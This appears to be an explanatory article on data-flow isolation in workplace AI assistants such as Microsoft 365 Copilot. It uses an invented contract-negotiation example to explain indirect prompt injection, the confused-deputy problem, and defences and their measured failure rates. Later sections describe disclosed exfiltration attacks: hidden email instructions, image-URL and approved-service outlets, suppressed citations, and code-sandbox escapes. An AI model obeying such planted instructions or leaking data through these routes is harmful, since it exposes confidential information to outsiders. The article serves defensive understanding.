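# Trust boundaries and data-flow isolation in AI assistants that read email, documents and chat

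## How a workplace assistant assembles what it reads

A workplace AI assistant answers requests about an organisation's email, documents and chat. It searches this material for relevant passages, passes them to a large language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next words), and returns the model's output to the user. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which runs inside Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, works this way.

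The passages have different authors, and different people are allowed to read them. Data-flow isolation means continuing to enforce those differences after the assistant has combined the passages. It aims to stop an outsider's text from steering the assistant and confidential text from reaching people who have no right to it.

### One request, three sources

In an invented example, Priya's company is negotiating a contract with an outside supplier. Everyone at the company calls the contract the Arden deal. Priya asks her assistant to summarise where the deal stands and send the summary to her colleague Tom. Three items in her account are relevant.

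| Source | What it contains | Who may read it | Who could have written it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier's email | An offer of £4.2 million, with delivery in March | Priya and the supplier | The supplier, or anyone else who can send from the supplier's account |
| Board paper | The most the company will pay, £4.6 million | Priya, Tom and Lee | Lee, the only person with editing rights |
| Team chat | Sam's warning that March is too late | Priya, Tom and Sam | Priya, Tom and Sam |

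None of the three sources is enough to answer Priya's question. The email contains the offer but doesn't show whether the company can accept it. Lee wrote the board paper before the offer arrived, and the chat is about a date, not the price. Tom needs to know that the price is within the board's limit and that the delivery date is the problem, which none of the sources states. That information would also be very useful to the supplier, who could raise the price by £400,000 and still be within the limit.

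Assistants merge sources because so much office work draws on several of them. Microsoft describes Work IQ, the layer that supplies Copilot with work data, as reasoning over information spread across emails, files, chats and meetings, and its training slides for the product list "Data is fragmented" as the problem it addresses. Microsoft reports that when its own staff use the assistant to prepare for a meeting, it now draws on earlier dealings with the same participants and previously shared documents. Microsoft also told customers that Copilot Chat in Outlook would expand between January and March 2026 from reasoning over one email thread to reasoning over the entire inbox, the calendar, meetings and other company data.

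All of this is a vendor's description of its own product, and it includes no measurement of how much better the merged answers are. The basic claim is still easy to believe, since anyone writing Tom's summary by hand would also open all three items.

### From question to answer

Priya's request first goes to what Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* calls the orchestrator, ordinary software that coordinates everything around the model. Along with the sentence she typed, the model receives Microsoft's standing instructions on how to behave. If the request is ambiguous, Copilot may also use a language model to fill in detail before the main work starts.

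Copilot then searches for material through Microsoft Graph, the gateway to an organisation's data in Microsoft 365, which also holds information about who works with whom and on what. The search uses a lexical index, which matches words, and a semantic index, which matches meaning, so it can find Sam's message about "the March problem" even if Sam never typed "Arden". Microsoft calls supplying the model with such material "grounding".

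The search covers only what Priya has permission to open. Microsoft states that access is "always scoped to the signed-in user's permissions" and, in its training material, that the same limit applies to the semantic index. If Lee and Tom have a private thread about Arden, Priya's request cannot retrieve it. Without this limit, any employee could use an assistant with a company-wide index to read everybody's mail.

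But the filter checks only whether Priya may read the item. It does not take into account the item's author or Tom, who will receive the result. The supplier's email passes because it is in Priya's inbox, and the supplier put it there by sending it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a study of an attack on Copilot, describes an adversary who has no account at the target company and no way to query its assistant. The only access the attack needs is the ability to email an employee who sometimes asks Copilot about work.

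Copilot now sends Priya's request and the passages it found to the model together. The *context* is all the text a language model receives when it produces one response. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the context is usually built for an agent, meaning an assistant that can act as well as answer. The software keeps the conversation as a list of messages and gives each message a role: system for the developer's instructions, user for the person's request, assistant for the model's earlier output, and tool for anything a search or other function returned. It then turns the whole list into one string of text, which it sends to the model.

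The roles record which channel a message came through, but not who wrote it. In this kind of agent, the supplier's email and Lee's board paper both arrive as tool results. The string in each result may contain a sender's name or a file title, but only as part of the text.

The model's next step depends on its tools, which are outside functions such as a mailbox search or a command to send a message. The software describes the available tools to the model in the context. Costa and colleagues represent the model and the tool as two functions. The model takes a conversation history and a set of tool descriptions, and returns either a request to call a named tool with particular arguments or a reply in plain language. The tool takes those arguments and the current state of the stored data, and returns some text and a possibly changed state. For example, sending a message changes the state, but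 searching Priya's mailbox does not.

These two functions run inside a loop. The software queries the model. If the output is a tool request, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the history and queries the model again; if the output is a reply, the loop ends. For the Arden request, the first round might produce a search for the deal, the second a request to open the board paper, the third a request to send a message with Tom as recipient and the summary as body, and the last a short reply telling Priya that the message has been sent. Each round's context contains everything from the rounds before it, so when the model writes the argument "Tom", the supplier's email is already in its context from an earlier round.

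A language model only produces text. The surrounding application either executes or refuses each tool call the model requests, so it is a natural place for a rule about which calls to allow. The simplest design that Costa and colleagues describe has no such rule, and its loop runs every tool call the model requests.

Microsoft's *Work IQ overview* describes ten generic tools that cover mail, calendar, files, people, chat and sites. The tools perform actions such as fetch, create and update, and a separate path specifies the item to act on. Every request runs as a specific user, and a policy engine checks each one against factors such as the path, the type of request, the user's identity and the content of the data. Microsoft's list of factors does not include who wrote the text that led to the request.

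The ability to send the summary is fairly new. In 2025, Reddy and Gujral wrote that Copilot had no way to send email by itself. Copilot Cowork, an addition that carries out multi-step tasks, does send email. It became available to organisations worldwide in June 2026, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Announces General Availability of Copilot Cowork Following Successful Preview* (2026). The help page that Microsoft (2026) published during the preview includes a sample request with the same structure as Priya's, which is to email the marketing team a summary of last week's campaign results.

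Cowork pauses for approval before it sends anything. Microsoft's *Application card* for the product calls this its primary safety mechanism. Priya sees a preview of the message and can approve it, approve it and skip the prompt for similar actions in the same conversation, or reject it. Microsoft tells users to check the recipients and the content. In the Arden case, the preview would show Tom's name and a paragraph about price and delivery. Priya could see that both were what she asked for, but it would be harder for her to tell which source had shaped which phrase.

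An answer that stays on Priya's screen takes a shorter route. After the model responds, Microsoft checks the answer further for harmful content, security, compliance and privacy, and sometimes searches again before the app displays the result. The answer cites its source documents where possible, which helps a reader verify it, but Microsoft warns that it may still contain statements found in none of them. Displaying an answer can also trigger a request to a server, because the app may have to fetch an image before showing it. EchoLeak used this kind of request.

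### Zones, boundaries and planted instructions

A *trust zone* is a set of content with the same possible authors and the same permitted readers. The Arden sources are in three zones, because no two rows of the table match. If Lee wrote a second board paper with the same readers and the same editing rights, it would be in the same zone as the first paper.

A *trust boundary* is the line between two trust zones, where a rule should decide what may cross. The rule can allow some crossings. Priya may tell Tom what the supplier is offering, even though Tom is not among the email's readers, and her request more or less asks the assistant to tell him. Copying the board's limit into a reply to the supplier would also cross a boundary, and nobody at the company would want a rule that allowed it. Text can also cross without anyone new reading it. Once the supplier's email is in the same context as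 the board paper, the supplier's words can affect what the model writes about the paper.

To apply any rule at a boundary, the software needs *provenance*, a record of where a piece of content came from and who could have written it. The name on an item is often a poor guide to who wrote it. Suppose Sam copies two paragraphs of the supplier's email into the team chat. The chat program shows Sam as the author, although the supplier wrote them, and every member of the chat may now read them. The chat's row in the table is therefore no longer accurate. A later section explains how software might keep this information with the content and work out who may read a summary of all three sources.

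Now suppose the supplier's email also says, in small grey type under the signature, that any summary of this deal should state the highest price the board has approved and be sent to the supplier's address as well. Priya would find the request absurd if she noticed it, but the model receives it in the same string as her own request. This is an *indirect prompt injection*, an instruction planted in content that an assistant reads and meant to change what the assistant does. It is called indirect because the person at the keyboard doesn't type the manipulative text. Microsoft calls this a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA, and gives hidden instructions in a SharePoint file as an example.

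Costa and colleagues illustrate the danger with a request much like Priya's. A user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager, but one of those emails contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. Microsoft tries to catch such instructions by running classifiers, programs that sort text into suspect and harmless, at several layers of the pipeline. Costa and colleagues object to relying on such defences because they are probabilistic, meaning a classifier might detect the planted instruction but is not guaranteed to.

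### Three meanings of "trusted"

Calling a source "trusted" can mean at least three things, and people who discuss these systems often don't say which they mean. The supplier's email shows that a source can be trusted in one sense but not in another.

Calling a source trusted can mean that it is allowed to give instructions. The assistant may take instructions from Priya and from the developers who configured it, but not from the supplier's email. Costa and colleagues likewise assume that user messages and the developer's settings are trustworthy, and that an adversary may have tampered with what tools fetch from untrusted sources. If the supplier writes "please confirm by Friday", the assistant should report the request to Priya and let her decide whether to confirm.

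The second meaning is whether a person is allowed to see the data. Priya is on this email's list of readers. Tom is not, though he is on the board paper's. Costa and colleagues treat this as a separate property from the first. In their example, a search of a company database returns confidential, trusted information, while a search of the public web returns public, untrusted information. The supplier's email is both confidential and untrusted, as a large part of any business inbox must be, so a rule that treated confidential data as safe to obey would fail on it.

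"Trusted" can also mean likely to be accurate. The supplier's email is a better source on the supplier's offer than anything Lee or Sam could write. An assistant that discarded it because an outsider wrote it would give Tom a worse summary, and possibly a wrong one if the chat mentioned an earlier price.

The board paper can fail in the opposite way. Lee is a colleague, and Priya and Tom are both allowed to read the paper, but its figure is wrong if the board raised its limit last week and nobody updated the file. Microsoft warns that Copilot can give outdated answers when a user points it at an earlier version of a file, and advises users to name the specific file and ask for its date. The permission filter doesn't prevent this, because Priya is allowed to open an out-of-date document.

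## Why the model does not keep its sources apart

The software around Priya's assistant puts both the supplier's email and the board paper into the context, so it can identify exactly where one ends and the other begins. This does little to keep the two separate once the text reaches the model.

### One sequence of tokens

Before a model can process text, software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a number. Microsoft's instructions, Priya's request and the three Arden sources become one long list. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the list, and the process repeats. In symbols, the model estimates p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ), where x₁, …, xₙ include every token of the supplier's email.

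A mechanism called attention lets each position in the list draw on all the earlier positions. The model uses the tokens themselves, along with numbers fixed during training, to calculate how much weight to give each earlier token. Any word in the email can therefore affect any word in the summary. No step in the calculation looks up who wrote a token or who may read it.

The assistant would be useless if the model could not combine information from different sources. To tell Tom that the price is within the limit, the model has to use both the £4.2 million price from the email and the £4.6 million limit from the board paper.

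The role markers, such as "user" and "tool", are also tokens in the model's input. The software inserts special tokens where each message starts and ends, and it can strip those tokens out of outside text so that whoever wrote it can't forge a real marker. But to the model, a marker is still just another token that affects its calculation. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the tool marker as meant for outside content that should be "incorporated, but never obeyed". Training makes the model more likely to treat the content this way, but no separate program checks that it does.

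Ye and colleagues measured how much a model relies on role markers to identify who is speaking. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role markers and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which marker a passage had. Because the wording never changed, the probe could learn only the effect of the marker. When they ran the probe on a conversation about gardening, the passages from one role scored 85% for that role with the correct markers and 83% with no markers. The same passages still scored 85% when the researchers marked the whole conversation as coming from the user. The model apparently inferred who was speaking from how the text read.

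The gardening conversation is one case on one fairly small model, although Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others. They also analysed 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probe measured the least role confusion and 70% where it measured the most. This correlation is strong, but it does not prove that role confusion caused the attacks to succeed.

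Perfect reading of the markers would still leave Priya with a problem, because the supplier's email and Lee's board paper carry the same one.

### The confused deputy

Computer security had a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the billing records.

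The compiler had permission to modify the billing file, but the user did not. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with both the user's authority and its own, with no way to specify which it was using for each file.

The same argument, applied to Priya's assistant, has three premises. One is that the assistant acts with Priya's authority, which is why it can open the board paper.

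Another premise is that text Priya did not write can direct how the assistant uses that authority. This is possible because the model reads all its input as a single sequence, but how often it happens has to be measured, and most model-level defences try to make it rarer. If a model never acted on an instruction in an email, this form of the argument would fail.

Access control checks only whether Priya may read an item, not whose words led to the request. So if the supplier's email gets the assistant to look up the board's limit, the system treats this as Priya reading her own files.

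Hardy's company first patched its system with a call that let the compiler "switch hats", meaning declare whose authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two hats. Hardy preferred to use a *capability*, a handle that both identifies a file and authorises its use. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who has no capability for the billing file cannot give the compiler one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally defined the problem in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* and related it to information-flow integrity, which concerns who could have influenced a piece of data.

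Hardy's repair depended on the compiler's programmers being able to find the line of code that wrote statistics and the line that wrote debugging output, and attach the right authority to each. Language models don't allow this, because when a model requests the board paper, no line of code corresponds to "because Priya asked" or "because the supplier asked". David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

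He also cites a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. This would stop the supplier, but it would also stop Priya, because an assistant that had read the supplier's email could no longer open the board paper.

### The comparison with SQL injection

David C mainly disputes the comparison with SQL injection that many programmers make. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a company's staff directory has a surname box, and the program builds its query by pasting whatever the visitor types into a line of SQL. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can change what the query does, and may be able to read or alter the whole database.

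The standard repair is the parameterised query. The programmer writes the query with a placeholder:

`SELECT email FROM staff WHERE surname = ?`

The program sends the surname to the database separately from the query. The database fixes the query's structure without the surname, then compares what the visitor typed with the surnames on file and never runs it as SQL. This holds for every possible input, and a programmer can confirm it by reading the code.

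A database treats instructions and data differently, whereas in a language model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". An assistant that pastes an email into its context resembles the unsafe version of the staff directory, but David C considers it dangerous to expect that inventing a placeholder will fix the problem.

SQL's grammar determines what counts as a command. English has no equivalent rule, and the model processes "the board has approved £4.6 million" and "state the price the board has approved" in the same way. The model also has to interpret an email to summarise it, whereas a database can match a surname without interpreting it.

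Sometimes the user wants the assistant to follow instructions in the material it reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, gives the example of an agent that learns to use software from a web page. Priya might ask her assistant to complete the supplier's order form by following the steps in the supplier's email. A rule that blocked every outside instruction would also block the steps she wants it to follow.

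Separation may still be possible. David C says only that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past separation that depends on the model, but lists as an open question whether anyone can build a model that provably keeps instructions and data apart. Some researchers have proposed adding a role signal to the numerical form of every token, which would give the model a stronger cue than markers at the start and end of a passage, though the model would still have to learn how to use it.

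### Marking, ranking and filtering

Until someone finds such a design, developers try to make planted instructions less likely to work.

The easiest method is source marking. The software wraps outside text in tags, or marks it consistently in some other way, before it enters the context, and the developer's instructions tell the model to treat marked text as data. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as part of a layered defence. David C accepts that marking makes an attack harder. But it only works if the model follows the instruction, and *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that a model may not do so without training on that particular scheme.

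Training can also teach a model to rank instructions by the channel they came through. OpenAI's order is system, developer, user, tool. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule exactly. The rule starts with all possible responses and goes through the roles from highest to lowest, at each one keeping only the responses that also satisfy that role's instructions. If none would remain, it ignores that role's instructions and keeps the previous set of responses.

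This rule applies only when instructions conflict, and a planted instruction doesn't have to conflict with anything. Priya asked the assistant to send Tom a summary. The supplier's hidden instruction is to send the supplier a copy too. The assistant could do both, so the rule, read literally, doesn't exclude the supplier's instruction. To exclude it, a higher-ranking message has to forbid the action or tell the model not to take instructions from tool results. The ranking also doesn't specify who may read what.

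To train the behaviour, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks in which a high-priority message sets a rule that a short program can check, such as keeping a PIN secret. A second model wrote lower-priority messages meant to get the rule broken, and revised them based on the results. The model under training earned a reward when the program found that it had followed the rule. Because a model could earn this reward by refusing everything, the researchers added harmless requests that looked forbidden. Without these requests, the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.95 to 0.83.

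Training raised the share of attacks that GPT-5-Mini, an OpenAI model, resisted from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal prompt injection test, which uses a fixed set of attacks. On CyberSecEval 2, a public test, the model's score rose from 88% to 91%. The training also lowered its win rate in ordinary chat against an older OpenAI model from 71% to 66%, and its score for how much users would like its style from 0.46 to 0.40.

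The third method puts a classifier, such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields, between the outside text and the model. The classifier gives each item a score, and the developer chooses the score above which to block it. A stricter setting stops more attacks but also blocks more genuine mail. The choice is hard for office email because it is full of legitimate instructions from outsiders, such as a request to return a signed copy. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording the same request.

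Some researchers look for better evidence inside the model. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted the role probes of Ye and colleagues into detectors for two open models. The detectors scored between 0.63 and 0.82 at separating attacks from harmless text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was exploratory, but a detector with scores in that range would make many mistakes in a busy inbox.

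According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, persistent attackers have got past all three kinds of defence. A later section describes an email that got past Microsoft's classifier in Copilot.

### Low failure rates and repeated attempts

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to test these defences, together with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attack attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

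One of the 41 scenarios is close to Priya's situation. A user asks for urgent emails, and a planted marketing email tells the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. To succeed, an attack generally had to cause the harmful action and leave no trace in the agent's answer.

The attackers had advantages that a real outsider usually lacks. They could see the conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one turn, so they couldn't adapt to the agent's reply. Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

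Newer models resist attacks better. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the company's account of its own tests, includes a benchmark built from attacks in a later round of the competition. TechFeed reports that the benchmark has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

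An attack that rarely works on the first attempt can succeed most of the time if the attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 4.7%, that gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, for a model with that single-attempt rate, Gray Swan measured 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. The measured rates rise more slowly because attempts aren't independent. Some scenarios give way quickly and others hold out.

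Guo and colleagues found the same gap when they paid 127 people to attack their trained model on its own kind of task. Only 0.4% of attempts succeeded, but the attackers eventually broke 11.7% of the tasks. Anthropic's card gives both counts for Opus 5, here with extended thinking, in which the model works through a problem before answering:

| Setting and safeguards | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
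| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding, model alone | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding, with injection classifier | 200 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a screen, model alone | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Operating a screen, with injection classifier | 200 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser, model alone | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Browser, with classifiers on incoming text and outgoing actions | 10 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

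The last row led to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is very good, especially since the previous model, Opus 4.8, failed in 81 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards. But seeing no failures in 129 scenarios doesn't show that the true failure rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of all possible ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. The test also covered only one developer's model inside that developer's product. Anthropic was still setting up a public bounty for attacks on Opus 5 when it published the card.

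Results from one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reported that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, withstood every attack in a restricted coding environment, but that when it operated a screen, attackers with 200 attempts got through 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards on. Attacks also change, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records that Gray Swan has repeated its competition through August 2026.

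A failure rate is an average over the attacks that somebody tried, whereas the guarantee for a parameterised query covers every input, however persistent or clever the attacker is. If the 0.2% rate applied to Priya's company and an outsider sent one email to each of 1,000 employees whose assistants read it, the expected number of successes would be two. The actual number might well be zero or much higher than two, because the employees all use the same model and an email that works on one assistant has a good chance of working on the next.

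In practice, an outside attacker often can't see why an attempt failed, and Anthropic points out that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. David C recommends logging failed tool calls for this reason. Poor feedback and the risk of detection make an attack less likely to succeed, but they don't limit what a successful attack can do.

### False statements that give no orders

Now suppose the supplier plants no instruction in the email but falsely writes that Sam has accepted delivery in March. The assistant then tells Tom that the price is within the limit and the delivery date is settled.

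Every defence in this section could work perfectly here without changing the result. The model used the email as data and did not obey it, which is what the tool marker is supposed to achieve. The email contained no instructions, so the model had nothing to rank. The sentence with the false date looks like one that suppliers write truthfully every day, so a classifier has little to detect. A quarantined model (a separate model call with no tools, explained in a later section) would also pass on the false date if its job was to report the delivery details in the email.

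The competition figures provide little evidence about this case. In 39 of the 41 scenarios in Dziemian and colleagues, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a particular harmful action, so a false sentence in a summary would not have counted.

Suppliers could already lie to Priya before she had an assistant, but the assistant can change who appears to be making the claim. If a message from Priya says "Sam has agreed" instead of "The supplier says Sam has agreed", Tom has less reason to check with Sam. Developers can tell the model to attribute claims to their sources, and this probably helps, but the model writes the attribution and can leave it out. Anthropic's card contains some evidence of a related weakness. A review of a draft cited internal reports and preliminary measurements suggesting that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents, other model instances working on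 part of a task, without verifying them.

A false statement can also end up in an action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that hostile data can corrupt the arguments of a tool call even when the agent follows no outside instruction. If the email gives a false bank account number for the supplier and Priya later asks the assistant to prepare the payment, the assistant may enter that number while following only her instruction.

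Authenticating the sender confirms that the email came from the supplier, but not that it is correct. Comparing sources is more promising in this case because Sam's warning in the team chat contradicts the email, and a good summary would tell Tom that the two disagree. That works only because Sam happened to write about the date. If the supplier had misstated something that nobody at the company had mentioned, the context would contain nothing to contradict it.

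## What the disclosed Copilot leaks show about the boundary

A false delivery date in a supplier's email could mislead an employee, but it wouldn't give the supplier any information. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers showed that text from outside a company could also make Microsoft's Copilot assistants leak the company's confidential information. In the attacks called EchoLeak and ReLeak, the attacker only had to send an email. In Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch, a link put the attacker's text into the user's own prompt.

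### One term for two faults

Aim Labs, the research group that found EchoLeak, called it an "LLM scope violation". *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) defines this as instructions from an untrusted source making the model "attend to trusted data in the model's context without the user's explicit consent".

This definition doesn't mention an outlet, a route for information to leave the assistant. If the supplier's hidden instruction makes the assistant look up the board's limit, that is a scope violation even if the answer never leaves Priya's screen. Other writers use the term differently. SiliconANGLE (2025) defines it as manipulating a model into leaking information beyond its intended context. Reddy and Gujral use it for cases where the assistant both violates its trust boundary and leaks internal data.

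These are two faults, because either can happen without the other. Suppose a hidden sentence in the supplier's email makes the assistant leave Sam's warning out of the summary. An outsider has steered the assistant, but no confidential data has gone anywhere. Now suppose the email is harmless and Priya asks for a polite reply to the supplier. The model mentions the £4.6 million limit because it seems relevant to the price, so confidential data reaches an outlet without any outsider asking for it. Confidentiality rules can also fail without an attacker. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* mentions a bug, since fixed, that let Copilot summarise emails labelled confidential.

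EchoLeak needed the model to follow a planted instruction and an outlet through which the data could leave, so blocking either one would have stopped the theft. But Sam's warning would still be missing from the summary even if every outlet were closed, and a model that ignored every planted instruction could still include the board's limit in a reply.

Ravia argues for a narrow term by comparison with older software flaws. A "buffer overflow" is any case where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Once engineers had a separate name for overflows in one region of memory, the stack, they could develop a specific defence, which places a known value there and checks whether it has changed. This is a good argument for precise names, and it also supports naming the steering and the leak separately.

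Ravia also writes that an email from outside should not be able to "relate to" privileged data from inside. Taken literally, this would rule out Priya's original request to compare the supplier's price with the board's limit. That comparison is legitimate because Priya asked for it. In EchoLeak, the email's sender decided what the assistant should look for and where the result should go, which makes it another case of Hardy's confused deputy.

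### EchoLeak

Aim Security co-founder Adir Gruss told Fortune (2025) that the team spent about three months working out how Microsoft 365 Copilot operated. Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it on 11 June, after Microsoft deployed a fix in May.

The researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the victim does not have to open the email, follow a link or approve anything, though the victim does still have to use Copilot. If the supplier had carried out the attack, Priya would have asked an ordinary question about the deal, and Copilot's search would have retrieved the supplier's email along with the board paper. The model would have followed the email's instructions and included an image in its answer, with the board's limit in the image's web address. When Priya's app tried to load the image, the request would have sent the limit to the supplier's server.

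Copilot opened only what the victim was allowed to open, so the permission filter worked as designed. Ravia lists four other safeguards that failed:

- Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions let the email through. The email read like ordinary business instructions to an employee, and Ravia considers such messages inherently difficult to detect, though not impossible.
- A filter was supposed to remove links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing one.
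- The browser would load images only from an approved list of sites. The list included a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch material from other addresses, so the request reached the attacker through an approved site.
- Copilot normally cites its sources, but the email told it not to cite that message. Reddy and Gujral note that the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

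Only the classifier was meant to stop the attacker from steering the model. The link filter and the list of approved services were meant to stop data from leaving, and both failed because of familiar web programming errors. The filter's rule was incomplete, and the list included a service whose full capabilities had not been considered. Programmers can correct such errors exactly, which they can't do with a classifier's misses. The citation was a weak safeguard because the model wrote it while under the attacker's influence.

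According to Ravia, the attack could have taken anything in the context, including the earlier conversation and whatever Copilot had retrieved from email, files and chat. The demonstration email was written to match many different office questions, so Copilot was more likely to retrieve it and the attacker didn't need to know what Priya would ask.

The flaw's number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration* gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that considers what an attacker could obtain, whether the attack needs an account, and whether the victim has to do anything. A high score means an attack could do serious damage, not that attacks are common.

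Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content. They also write that the patches reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external communications in some contexts. Excluding those communications keeps them from steering the model, but in Priya's case it would also exclude the supplier's offer.

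### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the research group became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced that the group had found three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The researchers had used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the agents, directed by the researchers, also analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted their next tests.

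All three attacks began the way EchoLeak did, with an email that Copilot retrieved while answering an employee's normal request. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Microsoft's protections against planted instructions stopped none of them. The attacks differed in how the data got out.

In the image attack, Copilot put confidential information into the web address of an image. When the browser loaded the image, Microsoft's Bing service passed the information to the attacker's server. Microsoft patched this flaw, CVE-2026-124115, on 15 November.

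The use of Bing is a reason to doubt that Microsoft's earlier repairs went far enough. Bing was on the list of approved image sites that Ravia published in 2025. SearchLeak, which Varonis disclosed in June 2026, had also sent data out through Bing, and Antipov describes the two channels as similar. It is unclear from the public accounts whether both attacks used the same function, but blocking one approved service seems to have left others that could also send data out.

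The document attack, CVE-2026-124132, used files that Copilot created. Copilot wrote confidential information into a link inside a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file, and a Microsoft background service that processes stored files later accessed the link. Antipov reports that in tests the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. A defence that checked only the answer on Priya's screen would have missed this, because the data left when another program processed a file that Copilot had saved. Microsoft patched the flaw on 11 November.

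The code attack, CVE-2026-78501, used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs short programs for tasks such as calculations. These programs run in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them. Microsoft stated in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox, but the researchers found a way to send data directly to an outside server. Microsoft patched this flaw on 17 September.

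It was the second known escape from Copilot's sandbox that year. In February, the security company Rubrik had reported another, which it named ChatMate, and Microsoft fixed it in April. Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開* explains that the sandbox had no internet connection of its own, but the server layer underneath it did. An attack that started with a document the victim uploaded could therefore open a two-way channel, letting the attacker type requests and receive answers based on the victim's data. The victim saw only a harmless reply about the document.

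The code attack is the only part of ReLeak with a public severity score. Antipov reports that the score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 after a revision. The catalogue entries for the other two flaws were still placeholders when Cato published. Cato said that an attacker could combine all three attacks, but it did not demonstrate them running together.

Cato had reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft therefore took four to seven weeks to repair the code interpreter and 12 to 16 weeks to repair the image outlet. The EchoLeak repair had taken about four months.

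### Hostile text in the user's own prompt

Varonis, a data security company, found Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch. In all three, the victim clicked a link containing text that became the prompt, so Copilot received the attacker's instructions as if the user had typed them.

The three cases involve two separate products, consumer Copilot for personal use and Microsoft 365 Copilot for enterprises. IT-Administrator's *Copilot verriet alles per Linkklick* reports that Reprompt, disclosed in January 2026, affected consumer Copilot and that SearchLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot. CoSnitch, disclosed in August 2026, also affected consumer Copilot.

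SearchLeak is the closest of the three to Priya's situation. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so The Next Web says ordinary phishing filters would probably not have flagged it. After one click, Copilot's enterprise search treated the attacker's text as a request and searched the victim's mail, calendar and files with the victim's permissions. It then put what it found into the address of an image. The software meant to remove the image acted too late, because the browser had started loading it while the answer was still arriving. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists email messages, meeting details and the codes people use to sign in to other services among the data at risk. Those codes could have given an attacker access beyond Microsoft 365.

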